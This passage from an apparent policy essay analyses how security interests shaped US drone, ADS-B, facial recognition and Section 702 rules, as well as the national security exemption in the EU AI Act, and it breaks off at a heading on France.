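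Airlines and pilots, who feared collisions, were also organised, and the Act includes a section on safety studies. None of its drone provisions dealt with what the cameras would record. Civil liberties groups had warned about aerial surveillance, but unlike the caucus, they had no jobs or factories to point to. This is close to what Wilson called client politics, except that one widely shared interest, air safety, had effective representatives.

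### Privacy and the warrant laws

Within weeks of the Act, the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and more than 100 other organisations and experts asked the FAA to write privacy rules for drones. The FAA refused in 2014, saying privacy was not an immediate safety concern. When it proposed rules for small commercial drones the next year, it put privacy outside their scope.

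EPIC sued the FAA twice in the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2016 the judges dismissed the first case because EPIC had challenged the FAA's refusal too late and its proposed rule too early. In 2018 they dismissed the second because EPIC had not shown that the final rule injured any of its members. No court decided whether the FAA had a duty to consider privacy. The second ruling shows how diffuse interests can be weak in court as well as in lobbying, because a small risk to everyone under a flight path gives no particular person an injury to sue over.

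The FAA's argument was reasonable, since its staff know about aircraft and its legal task is to keep flight safe and efficient. But in 2013 it had required the operators of six drone test sites to publish privacy policies, so it was able to set privacy conditions.

The Constitution did little to limit police drone surveillance, because the Supreme Court had held in the 1980s that police need no warrant to look down from public airspace. Idaho and Florida passed laws in 2013 requiring a warrant for most police drone surveillance, and around 18 states eventually did the same. The laws usually have exceptions for emergencies, and Florida's also has one for a high risk of terrorist attack. Some states later loosened their laws. Florida allowed police to watch crowds of 50 or more in 2021, and Illinois allowed drones over some public events in 2023, after a gunman killed seven people at a parade.

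Senators Rand Paul and Ed Markey, among others, introduced federal privacy and warrant bills, but none became law. In 2018 Congress added a note to the U.S. Code, "Unmanned Aircraft Systems Privacy Policy", which calls for operators to respect privacy under existing law but creates no new duty. Congress also ordered the FAA to publish details of government drone authorisations, except those that would reveal sensitive security or law enforcement activity. That order was to lapse once the FAA proposed a rule on identifying drones remotely, which it did at the end of 2019.

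Requiring warrants for drone surveillance would restrict only the state, so delivery companies had little to lose. Drone makers had more to lose because police were customers, and the trade group AUVSI argued against laws that singled out drones. Security demand is therefore a plausible reason that Congress has not passed a federal warrant law, but the evidence is weak because no such bill got far enough for an agency to stop it. The United States also has no general privacy statute for cameras of any kind, including those on private drones, and ordinary business opposition is enough to explain that.

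### Predators over protests

The state laws apply to state and local police but not to federal agencies, which fly the largest drones. Customs and Border Protection bought unarmed Predators to watch the borders but soon began flying them for other agencies too. It flew nearly 700 such missions between 2010 and 2012, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained.

In May 2020 Customs and Border Protection flew a Predator drone over Minneapolis during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. In June 2025 the agency confirmed that it was flying MQ-9s, which the Air Force calls Reapers, over Los Angeles to support immigration officers during protests against immigration raids. Both times it described the flights as support for federal partners. Congress had paid for the aircraft as border equipment, but no statute required the agency to keep them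 at the border or to get a warrant before filming a city from above.

### The exemption from broadcasting a position

Aircraft in busy airspace have to broadcast their position using a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). ADS-B Out transmits an aircraft's identity, position, altitude and speed about once a second. ADS-B In receives these transmissions and shows pilots the traffic around them. In 2010, the FAA adopted a rule requiring ADS-B Out, but not ADS-B In, by January 2020 to move air traffic control from radar to satellite positions.

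The Defense Department objected in 2007 that constant broadcasting would expose its aircraft. The 2010 rule made no exception for the department, and the FAA said then that setting different requirements for different kinds of operation would not be feasible. Hobbyists with inexpensive receivers later built public websites where anyone could follow almost any flight live. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI told the FAA that this endangered their missions. The NBAA (2019), a business aviation association, reported that the defence act for fiscal 2019 barred the Transportation Department from requiring ADS-B equipment on fighters, bombers and other special mission aircraft.

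In July 2019, the FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* created a wider exemption, which covers federal, state and local bodies.

1. An agency decides which broad types of mission are sensitive and would suffer if the aircraft broadcast its position. The rule's examples include counter-terrorism, border surveillance and the transport of important people.
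2. The agency applies to the FAA at the highest level. For military aircraft that means the Pentagon, and not the Army or a single unit.
3. The FAA checks the equipment and whether controllers can still keep aircraft apart. It makes no judgement of its own about security.
4. Crews may then fly any mission of that type without broadcasting, and need not ask again.

The security need was real, since a drug smuggler with a phone could have watched a surveillance aircraft approach. Under Stigler's test, the exemption should be about as narrow as that need. The FAA expected agencies not to use the exemption routinely, but it chose to approve whole categories and let each agency define its own. It also skipped the usual advance public comment, arguing that a delay would draw attention to the weakness. That argument is hard to accept because the Pentagon had raised the problem in a public filing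 12 years earlier and Congress's auditors had published a report on it in 2018.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet came in to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight and was not broadcasting its position.

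*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the analysis of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent accident investigator that Homendy chairs. The Pentagon had classed the helicopter's flight as sensitive because of its route and landing sites, so the crew did not have to broadcast ADS-B Out. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched the transponder to the mode that should have turned on ADS-B Out, although Army procedure was not to change modes in flight. The transponder had the wrong settings, so it sent no ADS-B data. Investigators found no ADS-B data from that helicopter since the Army installed the unit in April 2023.

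The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. Radar was already tracking the helicopter, and a broadcast would not have appreciably changed the timing of the controller's alert. The jet's pilots could not have seen the signal, because their aircraft had no ADS-B In.

AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reported that the NTSB found the main cause of the collision was the FAA's placement of a helicopter route very near the path that aircraft follow down to a runway. A helicopter over the riverbank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet had about 75 feet of clearance below a jet on that approach. The FAA had data showing that helicopters on two of the local routes and aeroplanes came within 500 feet of each other 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025, but it did not act on the data.

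Politicians have often blamed the accident on the exemption, which goes further than the findings. Homendy has said that the pilots would have avoided each other if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In. The jet was broadcasting, so a receiver in the helicopter could have shown it whether or not the helicopter was broadcasting too. But a receiver in the jet works best when every other aircraft broadcasts. The NTSB therefore criticised the Army's procedures, although it found that they did not cause this collision, and asked the Pentagon to let crews turn the broadcast on in flight.

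### The ROTOR Act

The Senate unanimously passed the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act in December 2025. The bill required ADS-B In by the end of 2031 and limited the military exemption. The deal behind the vote also aimed to strike a section of the new defence act that critics considered harmful to airspace safety, according to Plane & Pilot's *ROTOR Act Set for Passage in Senate*.

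The Pentagon had supported the ROTOR Act, but on 23 February 2026, the day before the House voted, it warned of "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks", according to Reuters' *Pentagon raises serious concerns on US Senate aviation safety bill* (2026). FLYING's *At Eleventh Hour, Defense Department Raises Concerns About ROTOR Act* reported that the Pentagon also complained that the draft left out changes the two sides had discussed. The Pentagon did not specify the costs or the risks, according to Duquesne Law's *U.S. House Rejects ROTOR Act after Pentagon Withdraws Support*, though Representative Mike Rogers said that fighters and bombers would be in danger if they had to broadcast their location. The bill's Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, replied that it already contained language on classified flights "at the Pentagon's behest", according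 to the Washington Examiner's *House fails to pass ROTOR Act after Pentagon raises late objections*.

The House voted 264 to 133 in favour of the bill. It failed by one vote because House leaders had used a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority (DLA Piper, 2026). Republicans cast all but one of the votes against it.

The margin was so small that the Pentagon's reversal very probably decided the result, but other factors contributed. MeriTalk reported that Sam Graves, the Republican chairman of the House Transportation Committee, objected separately because he thought the bill did not properly address the NTSB's findings. The 264 votes in favor would also have been more than enough to pass the bill under the ordinary procedure, which the leadership could have used the following week. In April the House passed its own, broader bill, the ALERT Act.

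In October the Army released an internal investigation that partly supported the Senate's position. It recommended ADS-B In receivers for flights over dense cities and ADS-B Out around Washington and the busiest airports. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) explains that the report stopped short of the Senate bill and did not state the Pentagon's official position, but it gave the senators a military source to cite.

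*Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by 17 November negotiators had settled the civilian provisions but were still arguing over the military ones, and that the two Armed Services committees had joined the talks. The negotiators announced a full agreement on 7 December.

| Version | Flights that may go without broadcasting | ADS-B In receivers |
|---|---|---|
| FAA rule, 2019 | Types of mission that each agency considers sensitive | No requirement |
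| Senate bill, December 2025 | "Sensitive government missions" only, with the FAA granting exemptions | Required by the end of 2031 |
| House bill, April 2026 | Extra exceptions for military operational security | FAA sets the standards |
| Agreement, December 2026 | Special missions, but no routine or proficiency flights and no transport of other federal officials | Required by the end of 2031 |

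The agreed text gives the FAA one year to rewrite its regulations and requires annual reviews of every exception. It also requires a report comparing how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reported that special mission aircraft keep an exception.

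The Pentagon's objections delayed the bill by more than nine months, during which the old exemption stayed in force, and brought the Armed Services committees into the drafting. They seem to have changed the substance only a little. Under the agreement, training flights like the one in January 2025 lose their exemption, which was the senators' main demand, and the 2031 deadline stays the same. The Pentagon's resistance may partly explain the exception for special missions, though the senators had accepted protection for classified flights before February. Congress still had to vote on the agreement, which its leaders expected to attach to a larger year-end bill.

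Passengers are a diffuse interest, but they did better here than Olson's theory would suggest. The victims' families had an intense personal stake, and ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) describes their repeated trips to the Capitol. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union with paid staff, wanted the same thing. This coalition formed only after 67 people had died, and it opposed an exemption that almost nobody had noticed in 2019.

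### Chinese-made drones

DJI, a company in Shenzhen, makes most of the small drones that Americans fly, including those of many police and fire departments. In 2017 the Army told its units to stop using DJI drones because of security flaws. Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones in 2019 and extended the ban to most federal purchases in 2023, with exceptions for security agencies. DJI denies that it shares customers' data with the Chinese government, but Chinese law can compel companies to assist the intelligence services.

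In December 2024 Congress gave the security agencies a year to review DJI's products. If none finished in time, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve any device with a radio, would add the company to its list of banned equipment. In December 2025 the FCC went further and listed all new drone models made in any foreign country, along with their main components. Models it had already approved stayed legal. In January 2026 it exempted Pentagon-vetted drones and those with enough American content until the end of the year.

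These rules shift regulation toward where a drone was made and away from the privacy protections EPIC had asked for, which concerned what any drone may record and who may keep the pictures. American drones can film back gardens too, so rules based on origin don't resolve the privacy problem.

Stigler's analysis of the oil quotas applies closely here. If the danger is data flowing to China, officials could test the software, require drones to work offline or ban only Chinese products. A ban that also covers new drones from allied countries protects American manufacturers, which had lobbied for restrictions on DJI and struggled to match its prices. There is also a military argument for protecting them. The war in Ukraine has shown how many cheap drones an army can use up, and a country that cannot build them depends on others. But wartime supply is a different aim from data security, and a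 subsidy could serve it without raising prices for fire departments. When Florida stopped its public agencies from using Chinese drones in 2023, police officers complained to legislators that the approved replacements cost more and failed more often.

### Longer flights, police drones and jammers

Since 2016 the standard rule has required operators to keep small commercial drones in sight, which makes most deliveries and long pipeline inspections impractical. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to propose a rule for longer flights, and the agency did so in August. The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet. In much of that airspace, drones would have to give way only to aircraft that broadcast their position, so the pilot of a helicopter that wasn't broadcasting under the military exemption would have to watch for drones.

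The FAA also eased its waiver process for police drones. Departments that wanted to send a drone to an emergency call ahead of officers, beyond the operator's sight, had often waited months for a waiver. In 2025 the agency began granting these waivers in days. It considers the risk of collisions and falling aircraft, but leaves the use of the video, including any facial recognition, to other laws.

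Powers to stop drones have grown as well. Jamming or seizing a drone can break federal laws against wiretapping and interference with aircraft. In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments from those laws for this purpose, and in December 2025 it extended similar powers to state and local police who complete federal training. These powers give the public some protection from drones over stadiums and airports, so they partly strengthen safety regulation. But counter-drone measures can also create hazards for aircraft. In March 2025 several airliners approaching Reagan National received false collision warnings, which Senator Cruz attributed to counter-drone tests by the Secret Service and the Navy on a frequency that the FAA had warned against using.

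### What delivery and inspection explain

Commercial demand can explain most of the opening of civilian airspace to drones. Film companies were among the first to win permission for commercial flights, in 2014, and Amazon, Google's sister company Wing, railways and electricity firms spent the next decade asking for permission to make longer flights. The European Union adopted common drone rules in 2019, including a route to flights beyond the operator's sight, without an American-style drone caucus or a war industry looking for customers. The United States would probably have adopted similar rules without them too.

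Security demand explains the order of events and the gaps in the rules better than commercial demand does. The 2012 Act gave police a quicker route to flying drones than it gave businesses. No warrant law covers the large federal drones that fly over cities, and the only company that profits from this is their manufacturer. The ADS-B exemption has no commercial explanation, since airlines gain nothing from helicopters that don't broadcast their position, and they supported the ROTOR Act. Commercial and security demand conflicted over Chinese drones. Farmers, surveyors and many police forces wanted them because they were the cheapest reliable machines, while the Pentagon and American manufacturers wanted them off the market.

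## Facial recognition and other police surveillance in the United States

American police had tracked phones and searched faces for years before most legislators knew there was anything to limit.

### Cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator, or "Stingray" after an early model, imitates a mobile phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and send their serial numbers, and police follow the signal of the one they want. Bystanders' phones respond too and may lose their connection, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the devices originated on foreign battlefields and counted at least 23 states where police used them.

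In May 2014, Baltimore police were searching for Kerron Andrews, a suspect in a triple shooting, according to Judge Leahy's opinion for a Maryland appeals court in *State v. Andrews* (2016).

1. A detective got a court order to record the numbers that Andrews's phone dialled. Such an order requires less evidence than a search warrant.
2. The phone company supplied coordinates accurate to between 200 and 1,600 metres, which led officers to a group of 30 to 35 apartments.
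3. Another detective typed the phone's serial number into a newer simulator called Hailstorm. Its display showed the direction of the signal, like the hand of a clock, and its strength.
4. The signal led to one apartment. Officers found Andrews on the couch with the phone in his pocket, and later found a gun in the cushions.

In January 2015 prosecutors told the defence that they had no information on how the police had found Andrews. They did not mention a Stingray until that May. The likely reason is an agreement, quoted in the Andrews opinion, that Baltimore's chief prosecutor made with the FBI in 2011 as a condition of the device's purchase. It barred police and prosecutors from describing the equipment in any court proceeding without the FBI's written approval. It also required them to seek dismissal of a case, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal how the device worked.

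An FBI agent argued, in a declaration quoted by the ACLU, that publicity about Stingrays would help suspects avoid detection. The need for secrecy was real, since a suspect can switch off a phone, but a sealed warrant application would have met it while still informing the judge. Techdirt's *FBI Says It Has No Idea Why Law Enforcement Agencies Are Following* (2015) reports that the FBI called dropping a case a "last resort" that it had never required. Some prosecutors made concessions anyway. Privacy SOS describes a Florida robbery defendant who was facing years in prison until his lawyer demanded evidence about a Stingray and prosecutors offered him six months' probation.

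The FBI agreements went beyond Olson's rational ignorance by keeping information even from people who cared a great deal about it. Police in Tacoma, Washington, bought a cell simulator with federal grant money, according to the ACLU of Washington, and local judges approved its use without knowing what it was. After a newspaper exposed this in 2014, state legislators voted 97–0 and 47–0 to require a warrant, according to HeraldNet's *Legislature approves warrant requirement for cell simulators* (2015). Police had gone six years without this requirement, mainly because nobody had known to propose it.

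Publicity did not always produce strict rules. In September 2015 the Justice Department told federal agents to get warrants in most cases. The Maryland appeal court also required warrants, and called the state's efforts to protect the technology "inimical to the constitutional principles we revere". But a Maryland bill to limit data collection and require annual reports died in committee, according to the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Tracking Your Phone*. In 2017 the state's highest court, the Maryland Court of Appeals, allowed simulator evidence in another case, *State of Maryland v. Robert L. Copes, Jr*, because the officers had relied on a court order in good faith.

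Records that the ACLU obtained by suing the FBI contain no sign of agreements after 2018 covering devices that local police bought themselves. But in 2020 the FBI still required police who borrowed its devices to use the results "for lead purposes only" and to find other evidence for trial. A defendant might then see only the other evidence.

### How a face search works

Police describe face recognition matches as leads too, and defendants often never hear of them. The software turns a photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar that list is to the one for each face in a database. It returns the candidates above a chosen score or, in some systems, the highest-scoring ones, however poor the match. An analyst then decides whether any of them looks like the culprit.

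Suppose a database holds one million faces, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A single search makes a million comparisons, so it returns about ten wrong matches. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 candidates; otherwise, all of the roughly ten candidates are innocent.

A larger database makes this worse. Clearview AI, a company that copies photographs from the internet, claimed to have 30 billion of them, according to Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*. At the same error rate, one search of that database would return 300,000 wrong matches. A usable system therefore needs a much stricter threshold, and any stranger who passes it will closely resemble the culprit. A witness who then picks the candidate from a set of photographs adds little evidence, because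 the software has already selected someone who resembles the person the witness saw.

In December 2019 NIST published tests of 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When comparing one photograph with another, many algorithms wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In database searches, African American women had the most false matches. At ten times the error rate in the example, a search of a million people would return 100 wrong matches instead of ten. The gaps varied widely between algorithms and were barely detectable in some of the most accurate ones. Several algorithms from Asian developers did about as well on Asian faces as on white faces, which suggests training data was part of the cause.

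NIST has continued testing, and the 2019 figures no longer describe the best products. The leading algorithms now find the right person among millions of police photographs more than 99 per cent of the time. False matches are rarer for every group, though differences between groups remain. Most of these tests use posed photographs, whereas a detective may have only a blurred frame from a shop's security camera.

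### Wrongful arrests and solved cases

By late 2023, there were six reported cases of police wrongly arresting Black people after a facial recognition search, according to Just Security. In January 2025, *The Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests and found that officers had often skipped basic checks.

| Person arrested | Place and year | Alleged crime | What pointed to a mistake |
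|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | Shoplifting and assault | He had been about 30 miles away |
| Robert Williams | Detroit, 2020 | Theft of watches | The witness had seen only the security video |
| Randal Reid | Georgia, 2022 | Thefts in Louisiana | He had never been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | Carjacking | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | Indecent exposure | He was about eight inches taller than the suspect |

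These cases are few compared with the number of searches. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system alone. But nobody keeps a full count of the errors, and a defendant who never learns of a search cannot report that it went wrong. In 2024 Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match.

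The police can point to successes with facial recognition. In 2018 a man who had killed five people at a Maryland newspaper refused to give his name, and officers identified him by searching the state's photographs. New York's police said that in 2019 they made 9,850 requests and obtained 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murders and 66 rapes. In 2023 Homeland Security investigators used face recognition and other tools on old images of child abuse, and reported more than 300 probable identifications of unknown victims in three weeks. When investigators are looking for a missing child, a correct match may end the abuse, and they lose only some time if a candidate is wrong.

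However, New York did not say how many of the possible matches led to convictions, or how many culprits detectives would have found anyway. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, provides better evidence. It compared 268 cities and found that the technology was associated with lower rates of violent crime. An earlier study from the same group linked it to wider racial gaps in arrests. Police forces that buy face recognition often buy other equipment and change their methods at the same time, so neither study can fully isolate its effect. The examples support using face recognition searches for serious crimes, with other evidence required before an arrest, more strongly than they support unrestricted use.

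### Local bans and their reversal

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. The ACLU's local branch and a coalition of community groups campaigned for the ban, citing error rates and the danger of constant tracking. Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, wanted a temporary pause instead, because the technology might improve and help to solve thefts. The city's supervisors passed the ban 8–1. The police were not using face recognition at the time, so the ban changed little for them at first. By the end of 2021, about two dozen state and local governments had passed some restrictions on the technology.

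New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020, a month after its police admitted using it through outside agencies. Murders rose from about 120 in 2019 to 218 in 2021, and the mayor and the police superintendent asked the council to lift the ban. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to allow searches for violent crimes. The murder figures did not show that the ban had caused the increase, since murders rose across the country in 2020, including in cities where police could search faces freely.

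The first results in New Orleans were poor. *Politico* obtained records of 15 searches from the following year. Nine found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Almost all of the searches were for Black suspects. In 2025, *The Washington Post* revealed that a private camera network had been sending officers live face alerts for about two years, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police chief suspended the alerts that spring.

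Newspaper reports that Norfolk detectives had been using Clearview without public knowledge led Virginia to pass a law in 2021 that barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval. A year later legislators replaced it with a list of permitted uses, including the identification of suspects, missing people, trafficking victims and the dead. Police chiefs supported the change, as did the Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members sell the technology. The new law requires software that scores at least 98 per cent for "true positives" in NIST tests, with little variation between demographic groups. That score measures how often the software finds someone who is in the database, so software could score perfectly even if it also returned ten innocent people with every search.

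California let a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023. Around 15 states had some limit on police use of face recognition by the end of 2024, but many of these laws allow searches under certain conditions, and few ban the technology outright.

### The companies' pauses and Clearview AI

In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, three large companies changed their policies within four days. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition service for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to police departments until there was a national law governing it.

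Researchers and civil liberties groups had pressed them for two years. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the similarity threshold at 80 per cent, which was too low for police work. The objection was technically fair, but 80 per cent was the product's default setting.

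The pauses cost these companies little because most police forces bought from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, which kept selling to them. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to want a national law because, according to Peltzman's argument, it would burden smaller competitors more than Microsoft.

Clearview depended on police customers. Illinois forbids companies to collect face data without consent, and the ACLU sued Clearview under that law. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. It can still sell to police and federal agencies in most of the country, and the Illinois law exempts contractors while they work for state or local government. The public therefore gained much more protection from searches by shops and landlords than from searches by the state. Just Security reported that the FBI was a Clearview customer,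 and in 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract with the company worth up to $9.2 million.

### No federal statute

Congress has never passed a law on police face recognition, while the European Union set limits in 2024. In 2019 the Democratic chairman of the House Oversight Committee, Elijah Cummings, and its senior Republican, Jim Jordan, both supported restrictions. Cummings died that October, and no law followed. Senator Markey and others introduced a bill for a moratorium on federal use in 2020 and again in later years, but it never reached a floor vote. Police groups and the vendors' association opposed such bans. Ordinary deadlock may be enough to explain why Congress has not passed a law.

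The lack of a statute left federal agencies to write their own rules, which they did slowly. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined seven law enforcement agencies in 2023. All seven had begun using face recognition services without requiring training, and staff ran about 60,000 searches before any requirement applied.

City bans do not bind federal agents either. Minneapolis stopped its police from using face recognition in 2021. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), an opinion piece by critics of the operation, reports that immigration agents scanned people's faces in the city early in 2026 with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that searches several government databases. According to internal documents published by the news site 404 Media in 2025, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs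 for 15 years, including those of citizens. The site also reported that the app had given two different names for one detained woman.

ICE planned to offer its facial recognition tool to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). Data about people in ICE records can also reach the officers who screen travellers at the border, according to Maine court records that Kimery (2026) reported on in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*.

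### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Companies that gather similar data from phone apps can sell it to police without a warrant. The Associated Press and the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in 2022 that one such company, Fog Data Science, offered local forces subscriptions for as little as $7,500 a year. Police also search records from networks of privately made cameras that read number plates. In 2025, 404 Media found that local officers had searched the largest network, Flock Safety's, on behalf of immigration agents.

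The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. It would have required agencies to get a court order before buying much of this data. The Biden administration opposed it because foreign governments and private buyers could still have bought the same records. The Senate never voted on it. The bill's failure is better evidence that security demand had an effect than the failure of the face recognition bills, because it had passed one chamber and the executive openly objected on behalf of police and intelligence services, though data brokers also had sales to protect. AI makes it much easier to combine such records into a profile of one person. That use was at issue when Anthropic refused to support mass surveillance of Americans.

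### The renewal of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies obtain overseas foreigners' messages and calls from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search the collected data for an American's communications without a warrant. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) describes improper searches connected with the racial justice protests of 2020, the Capitol riot and political figures.

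Civil liberties groups want a judge to approve searches for Americans. In April 2024 an amendment to require this failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law instead. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025.

The drop to 7,413 searches a year, or about 20 a day, weakens the officials' argument that warrants would be too cumbersome. Their stronger argument is that investigators often search early, before they have enough evidence for a warrant, so a warrant rule would prevent those searches. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) defends Section 702 by noting that it contributes to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. That figure shows the value of collecting foreigners' messages, which would continue under a warrant rule for searches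 for Americans' information.

Unlike the agreements on cell-site simulators, Section 702 has an expiry date, so its supporters must win a public vote in Congress every few years. In June 2026, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House then rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 (*House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned that losing the powers would "degrade our worldwide combat lethality", a statement the Senate Republican Leader circulated that week in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). In the Copenhagen School's terms, Congress was the audience for this security claim and did not accept it.

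Much of the opposition had little to do with privacy. Democrats refused to support an extension as long as President Trump wanted Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed the lapse on Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill. The vote is therefore weak evidence that supporters of a warrant rule had become strong enough to defeat the agencies.

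Collection also continued after the lapse on 12 June, because a court had approved a year of surveillance in March and the law keeps such approvals in force until they expire. Two Republican committee chairmen still asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

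After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, supporters tried to renew the law before the new Congress met. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that if they waited, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members who object to warrantless searches could then stop them only by voting against the whole defence bill.

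More than 25 civil society groups opposed that plan in a letter on 12 November and asked Congress to restrict purchases from data brokers. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the law, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702. The court's approval runs until 17 March 2027, after which the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each foreign target.

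## The national security exemption in the EU AI Act

Unlike the US Congress, the European Union has passed a general law on AI. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, bans a few uses of AI and sets testing, record-keeping and oversight duties for "high-risk" uses, including most police face recognition. Civil liberties groups and many members of the European Parliament wanted the Act to stop the authorities from identifying people by their faces in public places. The final Act covers police work, with exceptions to several of the bans, but excludes intelligence work entirely.

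The European Commission drafts EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then agree on a text. An interior ministry that dislikes a draft has an easier task than the Pentagon had with the ROTOR Act, because the ministry's own government votes on the law.

### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and excludes certain AI systems from the Act.

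| Phrase | Effect |
|---|---|
| "where and in so far" | The exemption attaches to a particular sale or use, and a product does not keep it for good |
| "placed on the market, put into service, or used" | It can apply to the first sale in the EU, to the first supply for use (including a system that an agency builds for itself) or to any later use |
| "with or without modification" | An agency can buy an ordinary commercial product and still be exempt |
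| "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Adding a civilian or police purpose brings the sale or use back under the Act |
| "regardless of the type of entity" | A private contractor doing this work is exempt, and an army doing police work is not |

The word "exclusively" in the exemption mainly affects sellers. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a company that offers face recognition for both policing and national security must make the product comply with the Act. But *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act's explanatory note on the exemption, lets an intelligence service use that same product without following the Act's rules.

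The Act divides duties between the "provider", who develops and sells a system, and the "deployer", who uses it. An intelligence service that buys a dual-use product still benefits from any accuracy testing the provider had to do, but the exemption frees the service from the deployer's duties, such as getting a judge's approval. It also frees the service from the ban on live face recognition, which covers use of the software but not its sale.

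A system can also lose the exemption. If police borrow a surveillance system from the army, even temporarily, they have to check that it complies with the Act before they use it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page makes this less clear by describing exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military or security purposes, although the exemption doesn't depend on what a system was designed for.

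The exemption depends on the purpose for which an AI system is used, so the type of agency using it matters little. In Ireland, the Garda Síochána handles both ordinary policing and domestic security, so the Act could apply to an officer's use of AI for one task but not for another on the same day.

### How "military" became "national security"

The Commission's draft of April 2021 excluded only systems for military purposes. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, proposed excluding national security too. A year later the member governments agreed on a much wider exclusion. The Parliament kept the Commission's wording in its position. Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a deal in December 2023.

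| Text | Purposes outside the Act | Must the purpose be exclusive? | Does it exempt contractors explicitly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Yes | No |
| Council position, December 2022 | Military, defence, national security and anything else outside EU law | No | Yes |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Military | Yes | No |
| Final Act, 2024 | Military, defence and national security | Yes | Yes |

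The governments got the purposes they wanted and the clause about contractors, and the Parliament got the word "exclusively" restored. Because of that word, companies that sell to both police and intelligence services still have to follow the product rules. An undated later draft, in Algolia's *Article 2*, has the same two-part structure as the final article and differs only slightly in wording.

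### The French campaign

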